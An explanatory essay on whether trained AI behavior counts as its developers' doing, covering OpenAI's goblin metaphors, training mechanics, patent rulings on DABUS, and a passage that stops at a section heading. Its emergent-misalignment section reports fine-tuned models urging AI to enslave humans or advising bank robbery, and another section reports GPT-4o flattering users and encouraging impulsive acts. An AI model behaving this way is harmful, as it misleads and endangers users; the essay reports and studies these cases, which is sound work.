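# When a Learned System's Behavior Stops Being Attributable to Its Developers

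## What does it mean to attribute a machine's behavior to its developers?

To attribute a machine's behavior to its developers is to treat what the machine does as something they did. For most of the history of computing, this needed little argument because programmers wrote the rules that computers followed. The developers of today's AI models directly specify far less of their models' behavior. They choose the training data, the objective and the tests, and an automatic procedure then sets the billions of numbers the model uses to produce its answers. Courts, patent and copyright offices, philosophers and AI companies disagree about when the output of such a model still counts as its developers' doing, partly because "attribute" can mean at least four things.

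OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case in unusual detail. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the models behind ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, although no employee had written it into them or wanted it. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Staff eventually traced the habit to a feature that let users pick a personality for the model. To train the "Nerdy" option, OpenAI used a reward signal, an automatic score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI designed the signal to encourage a playful, nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" also tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".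 As training went on, creature words also became more common in answers produced without the Nerdy instruction, at nearly the same relative rate as in answers produced with it.

### Cause, intent, credit and accountability

Causal attribution is the claim that someone's choices were among the causes of an output. The goblins are attributable to OpenAI in this sense, because its reward was among their causes. The evidence for this is strong for the Nerdy personality. For everything else, OpenAI infers that the habit transferred, which seems likely.

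Attributing intent, which means claiming that someone meant to bring about an output, is harder to justify. OpenAI meant to get playful language, and goblin metaphors are one form of it, but the company says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly", so it did not intend the goblins.

Suppose one of the metaphors was good. No one has an obvious claim to credit, meaning standing as its inventor, author or discoverer, since no employee thought of it and neither did the user who read it. Accountability is the duty to explain, repair or pay for an outcome, whether or not one intended it, and OpenAI readily accepted that duty. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words.

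None of this is unique to machines. Parents do a great deal to shape a child's character, but when their grown daughter wins a chemistry prize, the credit is hers. When she was six and broke a neighbor's window with a ball, they paid for the glass, though they hadn't intended the damage. A dog trainer takes credit if the dog wins at a show. If the same dog bites the postman, the training may be one of the causes, but the owner probably pays. A novelist who invents a clever burglary gets full credit for the plot. If a reader copies it, the book helped cause the crime, but only the reader intended it, and the reader must answer for it.

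US copyright law deliberately gives employers credit for their employees' work by allowing a company to be "considered the author" of what its staff write for it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals ruling about a computer-generated picture, the D.C. Circuit emphasized the word "considered". A human employee creates the work, and the law immediately transfers authorship to the employer. An employer can therefore be credited with a manual without having written or even imagined a sentence of it.

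In everyday talk, people use the word "responsible" for all of this without distinguishing the meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts hold people morally responsible only if they had a causal connection to the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and could choose freely how to act. The concept also overlaps with accountability, liability and plain causality, according to the same entry. OpenAI was responsible for the goblins in the sense that it helped to cause them and had to fix them, but it did not produce them knowingly.

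The conventions for attribution are probably least settled when it comes to credit. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have solved a famous open problem himself, with help from the company's model Claude. On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credited this solution to an internal Claude model and said its researchers had read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. The difference may reflect how much people contributed in each case, or only how each announcement described their contribution.

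### Developer, deployer and user

Attributing a model's behavior to people also requires specifying which people. The developer is the person or organization that designs and trains the model. The deployer offers it to others in a product or service, and the user gives it instructions. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, while a bank that uses somebody else's model on its help page is only a deployer. In the goblin case, all three roles contributed to the behavior. OpenAI provided the reward as developer and, as deployer, wrote the instruction for the Nerdy model to be playful. Users had selected the personality.

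"The developer" is usually many people, which creates what philosophers call the problem of many hands. A standard example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the analysts who studied the case found it hard to blame any single person. The Therac-25 ran on ordinary hand-written software, so this difficulty arises even without training, which adds a different one.

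### Programming and training

A programmer writes instructions, and the computer carries them out. An online shop might ship orders over $50 for free because someone wrote a line comparing the total with 50. The program can still surprise its author, because two rules may combine badly or someone may have typed 5 instead of 50. But everything the program does comes from lines that a person wrote, and someone else can read those lines and change the behavior by editing them.

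A developer who trains a model also writes a program, but that program adjusts numbers. The model begins with numbers that produce nonsense. The program runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from what the training objective favors, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) describes the result as computer code together with numerical values, or "weights". A model's learned behavior is what it does because of those weights, which contain no written instruction such as "mention goblins" (the next section explains how such behavior arises).

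The goblin case shows both kinds of control. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding product. That instruction is ordinary text, and OpenAI published a short command that lets users delete it. There is no such command for the habit itself, which is spread through the weights.

### The instrument view from Lovelace to CONTU

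The instrument view, the idea that a computer only carries out what people have set it to do, is older than any working computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

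Lovelace's claim still allows a computer to produce answers that nobody already knows. In an earlier note, she pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had calculated by hand, the published results agreed exactly on only 101, and she expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation. An unexpected output therefore doesn't contradict her claim unless it comes from a method nobody knew how to order.

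The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made two replies to Ada Lovelace. The more famous but weaker one is that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, and he expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine. This is fair, but it leaves open who should get the credit. His stronger reply rejected the assumption behind the criticism, that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. He had also set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from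 the replies to predict the next. Yet that program only followed its instructions, so unpredictability alone does not distinguish a machine that learns from one that follows a written program.

Turing's other reply to Lovelace concerns machines that learn. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate some sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine able to pass for a human in conversation. He proposed writing a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. Whatever the machine did just before a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and whatever it did just before a reward would become more likely. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behavior. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the whole aim is a clear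 picture of the machine's state at each moment. Given this difference, Turing thought that the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange". He added in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

He also described learning as a search for behavior that will satisfy the teacher, and supposed that a very large number of behaviors would. This matters for intent because the teacher chooses the test, while the search determines which of the many passing behaviors the machine learns. For example, a scorer that rewards playful prose will accept puns, mock-heroic asides or mentions of goblins.

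Lawyers first met the question in copyright filings. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965) lists a musical composition from an earlier year, then an abstract drawing and various compilations, all the "work" of computers. The examiners saw that they could not refuse everything made with a computer, since a typewriter is also a machine. In the Office's annual report, published in 1966, Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, wrote that the answer depended on whether a person had essentially created the work, using the computer only as a tool, or whether its creative elements were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". He allowed that either answer might be right in a given case.

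Twelve years later a commission that Congress had created came down on one side. The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, in its *Final Report* of 1978, found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship to a work. The commission, known as CONTU, called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and gave its reasons in two sentences that contain three separate premises. A computer functions only when a human activates it, directly or indirectly. It does only what it is directed to do. And it does this in the way it is directed to. (The "only" that Turing had missed in Lovelace is back.)

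CONTU based this on its investigations and on "society's experience with the computer", and remarked that artificial intelligence had not yet come to pass. It was describing the machines of 1978, much as Lovelace had described the engine in front of her. It said that the author is whoever uses the computer, not the program's developers, and that authorship of the program is entirely separate from authorship of what someone makes with it, as a book is separate from its translation. The passage still carries legal weight, and the D.C. Circuit quoted it in 2025. But the judges used it as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, which does not depend on whether the passage describes a trained model correctly.

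For a payroll program all three premises hold. For a trained model the first still holds, because somebody has to start it, even if it then works alone for hours. The premises about direction are the problem, most clearly the third, that the machine works in the way it is directed to. OpenAI directed its model to be playful, but nobody directed it to do this by mentioning goblins. Nobody at the company knew which weights would have that effect, so nobody knew how to order that method. When goblins also turned up in answers where no one had asked for playfulness, the second premise looked doubtful too.

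The processor still performs every multiplication exactly as its instructions require, as a defender of CONTU can point out. Turing similarly argued that the rules by which a learning machine operates never change, and that learning alters only more modest, temporary rules. But defending the premise this way makes it useless for deciding authorship, because copyright protects expression, and the way a processor carries out multiplications doesn't show who chose the words. A patron who orders a cheerful mural has also directed the painter loosely, but few people would call the patron the author of the brushwork.

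## How does training produce behavior that nobody specified?

A model in training can't follow instructions, so the developer has to turn the desired behavior into a score. Many different behaviors can earn a good score, as Turing expected of his child machine, and models that score equally well may behave quite differently outside training.

### How the numbers change

A model's weights are also called its parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training them to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Each position on the ground stands for one setting of the parameters. The height there stands for the loss, J, which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones on the training examples. At every step, the program changes each parameter as follows:

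$$\theta_i \rightarrow \theta_i - \epsilon \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here θᵢ is one parameter, and ∂J/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss, or how quickly the loss would rise if this parameter increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. The learning rate, ε, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go downhill. Training may settle in a dip that isn't the lowest point. The program usually calculates the slope from a small random batch of examples instead of all of them, so chance affects the route.

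People choose the examples, the structure of the model, the loss, the learning rate and when to stop training, but no one chooses the final value of any parameter θᵢ.

A chat model goes through several rounds of this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that was standard around the time ChatGPT came out. Developers first trained a "base" model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on narrower material, beginning with about 10,000 examples of questions and good answers. Next, people compared pairs of answers, and developers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. Finally, the chat model wrote answers to new prompts, and the updates made high-scoring answers more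 likely. In this last stage, the procedure looks for the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward r for the model's answers y to the prompts x. D_KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model before this stage. Developers set β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref.

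Developers also decide who rates the answers, what instructions the raters get and which prompts to use. But nobody writes down the standard the reward model uses to score answers, because that standard is a set of learned parameters. For mathematics and code, developers often check automatically whether the answer is right. Training recipes have grown longer. According to Lambert, some developers now train several specialist models separately and then train a final model to combine their skills, and NVIDIA used more than ten specialists for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

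### A thousand photos and two rules

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells dogs from cats and has 1,000 labeled photos, 500 of each. All the dogs happen to be huskies on snow, and all the cats are indoors. (Huskies on snow are Hanada's illustration of a misleading pattern. The numbers here are invented.)

The model uses two features: x₁ is 1 if the animal has a dog's muzzle and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if there is snow and 0 if not. It calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "dog" if the result is above 0.5. Its only parameters are w₁ and w₂. The correct result is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and the loss is half the average squared error.

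Every training photo has both features or neither, so only the sum of the two weights matters:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - w_1 - w_2\right)^2$$

The loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The slope is the same for both weights, so every update adds the same amount to each, and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts with w₁ at 0.6 and w₂ at 0 ends with 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the starting values gives 0.2 and 0.8. One model relies mostly on the muzzle and the other mostly on the snow, but both get all 1,000 photos right.

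Then people use the two models on 1,000 new photos, which include 100 dogs on grass and 50 cats on snow. The muzzle model still gets everything right. The snow model calculates 0.2 for a dog on grass and 0.8 for a cat on snow, so it gets all 150 of these photos wrong.

The developer chose the photos, labels, features, loss and learning rate, and none of those choices favored muzzles over snow. Which one the model relied on depended on the starting values, which usually come from a random number generator. Testing the models on photos held back from the original thousand would not have revealed the problem, because snow would have matched the labels in those photos too. Adding one photo of a dog on grass to the training set would have left w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 as the only solution with zero loss.

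Machine learning researchers often call this underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Large models make it much worse because they also learn which features to use, so their developers can't even list the rules that would fit the data. In the example, the developer's photos made the mistake possible, and a careful person might have noticed all the snow, but the developer didn't tell the model to look for snow.

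### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks paired with answers that contained security holes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*, gives the main results. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, as the researchers intended. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

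The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

A natural explanation is that the examples fit two rules, "write insecure code" and "do harm", much as the photos fit two. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence consistent with this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any one of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for ways to make money quickly and answered "Rob a bank." Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

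Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment in another model by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A numerical reward carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they suggested that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

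Other researchers doubt parts of this account. Li and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with misalignment can differ greatly between models trained on different data, and that prompting a model to play an evil character affects it differently than fine-tuning does. When they rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that just 40 safe examples seemed at first to cure a model trained on risky financial advice, and the cure appeared to last. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

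The size of the effect is also hard to compare across studies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and separately measured eight kinds of bad behavior, from deception to discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as still contested.

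Whether anyone could have predicted the behavior matters for attribution. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the layer of each model where the fit was best, though the pattern also held in many other layers. The method predicts only which prompts will get bad answers from a model trained on harmful data, and a developer who didn't suspect the data would have had no reason to do the calculation.

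Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fitted the narrow data as well without the broad damage, but found no strong examples. Many solutions may fit the data in principle, but the training procedure seems to favor the harmful ones fairly reliably, so the outcome may be less arbitrary than the choice between muzzles and snow. Even if developers could not have foreseen the result of fine-tuning a model on insecure code in 2025, they can hardly call it unforeseeable today.

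### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, though nobody at OpenAI was trying to train a bad model. The release finished on April 25, and the problem became clear over that weekend. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

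OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

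Changing the weights on training signals can cause training to reward flattery without anyone deciding that it should. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.60. The order flips at 62.5%, so a modest change near that threshold can reverse which answer training rewards.

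OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before it released the GPT-4o update. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

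OpenAI did not intend the flattery, and the exact mix of causes is still partly a guess. But people at the company had thought of this risk, and the company decided to release the model. The flattery is therefore much harder than the goblins to describe as something training produced without the company's knowledge.

### Writing down what the developer intends

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, so the behavior clearly went against the company's stated intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update in February 2025, along with early results on how well its models followed the document.

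Anthropic has a similar document for its model Claude. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed description of Anthropic's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). It lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so even this statement of the developer's intentions is partly the output of a trained model. Anthropic adopted the text and published it as its own, which is probably enough to make the intentions Anthropic's.

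Without such a document, a company can always say afterwards that it never intended a bad answer or had always intended a good one. The document lets anybody write test questions for a given passage and count how often the model departs from it, but someone still has to run the tests, as the GPT-4o episode showed. No document can list every possible habit, and people writing about honesty and safety are unlikely to anticipate a habit involving goblins.

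A company's written intentions can also count against it. A rule against flattery is good evidence that OpenAI didn't want flattery, but equally good evidence that it knew flattery might happen.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

Even when nobody foresaw a behavior, it may be possible to find out afterwards where it came from. The most direct test would be to remove one training example, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this for every example would mean as many training runs as there are examples, which is out of the question for a large model. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

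$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

In this formula, z is a training example, z′ is the output someone wants to explain, and θ* is the parameters at the end of training. L is the loss on a single piece of text, and ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how those slopes change as the parameters change, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for this curvature. The result is a single number that is large when a training step on z would shift the parameters in a direction that makes z′ more likely.

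The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach. H is also far too big to invert for a large model, so researchers use approximations. Removing a single example may also change nothing if many others teach the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies this redundancy as one reason these methods perform worse.

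Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work. They collected every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then trained one model with those sentences and one without. For the cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the collected sentences highly. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind. The figure was only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%.

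With one of the methods, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. These sentences counted as misses, but they may well have helped the model learn the fact. The retraining results are a bigger problem for tracing facts to their sources. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. When retrained without the supporting sentences, it still got about 400 of those right, either because the filter had missed some sentences or because the model had pieced the facts together from indirect evidence. These were small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the results may differ for the much larger models in commercial use.

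Changing a training example with a high influence score won't necessarily change the behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. Different methods can also disagree, which would tempt parties in a lawsuit to pick whichever one supports their claim. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method this way.

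Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the origin of the misaligned "personas". Because the models' training data was not public, they searched a million web documents from an open collection. The documents that most strongly activated the relevant features were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The stories' resemblance to the behavior is therefore not enough to show that they caused it.

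OpenAI explained both the goblins and the flattery largely by its reward signals and named no training documents. Tracing behavior to a reward signal leads to a decision that someone at the company made, which is more useful for attributing the behavior to the company than a list of influential web pages. But it requires access to the reward signals, which outsiders rarely have.

### Four kinds of behavior, and what is left over

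A behavior is specified if a person wrote the rule that produces it. Very little of what a chatbot does is specified in this sense, although a fixed limit on answer length would be. When OpenAI's Codex obeys its instruction against goblins, the behavior is a borderline case, because a person wrote the instruction but the model's tendency to obey instructions comes from training.

Most of the behavior developers are proud of is intended but learned, such as answering a question instead of continuing the text. The insecure code in Betley's experiment is also in this category. The flattery in GPT-4o was unintended but foreseeable, and OpenAI had foreseen it as a risk. The goblins were unforeseen but traceable afterwards. So was emergent misalignment when Betley and colleagues found it, since they knew which dataset they had added, but it is foreseeable for a developer who repeats the experiment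 now. The category depends on what people could reasonably have known when they trained the model, so the same behavior can change category within a year.

Whether any behavior falls outside all four depends on what "traceable" means. A useful standard is that someone can point to a particular choice, such as a dataset or a reward, and show that a different choice would have prevented the behavior. Tracing an output to a training run that somebody started is too weak a standard, because every output of a trained model meets it. By the stricter standard, some behavior probably does fall outside all four. The snow model preferred snow because of its random starting values, which nobody picked for a reason. A fact that a model still reproduces after the removal of every sentence known to support it has no identifiable source either. There may be many harmless quirks of this sort, since companies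 mostly investigate the ones that people complain about.

Welcome surprises are harder to classify. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, its developer certainly intended it to be good at mathematics, so solving hard problems is behavior that was intended but learned. But nobody at the company foresaw the particular proof, and it may be impossible to trace it to anything more specific than the training as a whole. The developer can truthfully say it meant the model to solve hard problems, but not that it meant the model to produce this proof.

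## Who invented what a machine devised?

Mathematicians can argue for years about who deserves credit for a proof, but most patent systems require an applicant to name the inventor, and if nobody qualifies there is usually no patent.

Stephen Thaler, an AI developer from Missouri, has spent years testing this rule. (He also brought the copyright case over a computer-generated picture that the D.C. Circuit decided in 2025.) He calls his system DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. By his account, it is a "Creativity Machine" made up of neural networks, some that generate ideas and others that evaluate them. Random disturbances make the generating networks combine what they have learned in new ways, and the evaluating networks select the combinations that seem new and useful.

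Thaler says that DABUS came up with two inventions without anyone giving it a problem to solve. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with pits and bulges that improve grip, help heat pass through and let containers lock together. The other, the "Neural Flame", is an emergency beacon that flashes about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from competing signals.

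When Thaler applied for British patents in 2018, he wrote on the forms that he was not an inventor. His patent attorney later described the invention as "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". For the American applications, Thaler signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself.

Stephen Thaler could have avoided a lot of trouble by naming himself as the inventor on his patent applications instead of his AI system, DABUS. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents his side of the dispute, taking credit for DABUS's work would have been unfair to people who do their own inventing, though not to DABUS.

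Thaler was DABUS's developer, user and owner, so the courts never had to divide credit between a company that trained a model and a customer who used it.

### Why the inventor must be human

The main American ruling is the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which held that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, so the judges saw no need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, which they called "metaphysical matters". In a case about another statute, the Supreme Court had held that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Patent Act. The Act calls an inventor "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor.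 The judges didn't decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but they noted that Thaler had needed to sign this statement on his system's behalf.

Thaler replied that another section of the Act offers patents to "whoever" invents something, and that lawyers read "whoever" broadly. The judges answered that this section is subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on a provision that the way someone made an invention doesn't count against its patentability. The judges held that this provision concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who can be its inventor.

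The ruling does not depend on what DABUS did, so the result would be the same for a far more capable system. The same court had already held that corporations cannot be inventors. A company that trains a model can own a patent, but only people can be the inventors.

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an inventor must be a natural person. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and the court held that the Act's structure allows no other reading.

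Australia was an exception for a few months after a trial judge, Justice Beach, held in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and can refer to a thing as well as a person. He also thought that DABUS's owner had the clearest claim to the patent. An enlarged appeal court reversed his decision in 2022. Brooks Kushman's *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026) explains that the appeal judges focused on where the right to a patent comes from. Under the Australian statute, that right starts with the inventor and passes to others, and the judges concluded that its origin "lies in human endeavour". Beach's point about English is fair, but the statute requires an inventor who can hold and transfer rights.

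### Can the machine's owner have the patent anyway?

Thaler wanted to own the inventions himself, not to have DABUS own them. His fallback argument in Britain was that he owned them because he owned the machine, under the doctrine of accession, by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf.

The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument for two reasons. The 1977 Act allows patents to go to the inventor, to people such as employers who have a better claim, or to the successors of either, "and to no other person". All of these claims depend on there being an inventor, and there was none here. The judges also held that accession applies only to tangible property produced by other tangible property, and an idea for a container is not tangible.

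The distinction also makes practical sense. A calf has to belong to someone, but the law can leave an idea unowned because any number of people can use it at once.

The judges expressly declined to consider whether the law should allow patents on advances that machines make autonomously, or whether it should broaden the meaning of "inventor". They also said the case "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

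### Naming the person instead

In Germany, Thaler gave the courts four versions to choose from. The first named DABUS as the inventor and the second named nobody. The third named Thaler, but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention. The fourth named Thaler as the person who prompted DABUS to generate it. (The verb in the original ruling of the Bundesgerichtshof (2024) is "veranlasst", which means "caused" and doesn't imply that he typed a prompt.)

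In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, accepted only the fourth version, which presented DABUS merely as a means that Thaler had used. The third had left it unclear whether Thaler or DABUS was the inventor. The judges held that people can be inventors if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive in itself. They left open what kind of contribution is enough, but the possibilities they listed include making or owning the system, programming or training it in a special way, starting the search and choosing among the results. A developer could therefore still qualify as an inventor in Germany.

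The judges were confident that a human contribution can always be found, because no known system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". This reasoning has the same weakness as CONTU's premise that a computer functions only when a human activates it. It shows that people are among the causes of every machine-made invention, but being a cause is not enough for credit. The requirement of significant influence is supposed to address this, but nobody checked whether Thaler met it, because the German patent office doesn't normally verify who the inventor is. The Artificial Inventor Project overstates the position in Germany when it reports that a human need only cause an invention to be made.

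Thaler tried the same approach in Britain, filing new applications that named him as the inventor because he had caused the inventions to be made. According to the project's website, the High Court ruled against him in 2025, and an appeals board of the European Patent Office upheld a similar refusal in February 2026.

### Did DABUS invent anything unaided?

No American, British, German or Swiss court found as a fact that DABUS devised the inventions. The US patent office had not challenged Thaler's account, so the Federal Circuit assumed it was true. The UK Supreme Court did the same and stressed that the question had "never been investigated". The German remark about human preparation suggests that DABUS did not devise them on its own, but the judges took that remark from legal literature and did not examine DABUS.

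Switzerland came closest to investigating how DABUS had arrived at the invention. After a hearing in October 2024, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) asked Thaler for evidence. He said that no user had given DABUS a problem, and that it had formed chains of concepts and converted them into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The Swiss patent office replied that this was technically impossible without more human input, but couldn't say what that input was.

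The judges doubted Thaler's account but decided that they didn't need to settle the matter. Both sides agreed that he had helped to supply the data and train the system. He had also received the result and recognized that it could be patented. Together, these facts were enough to make him the inventor, and the court ordered the Swiss patent office to continue its examination with his name on the application. For nearly seven years, Thaler had denied inventing the container, and he had asked to be named its inventor only as a last resort.

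The Swiss ruling gives some weight to recognizing an invention. Most of the scholars the judges consulted would credit the person who sees the output and realizes that it is patentable, because the law protects inventions however someone arrived at them, even by accident. The judges found this view understandable but were less sympathetic to crediting whoever owns or pays for the system.

### The applications in other countries

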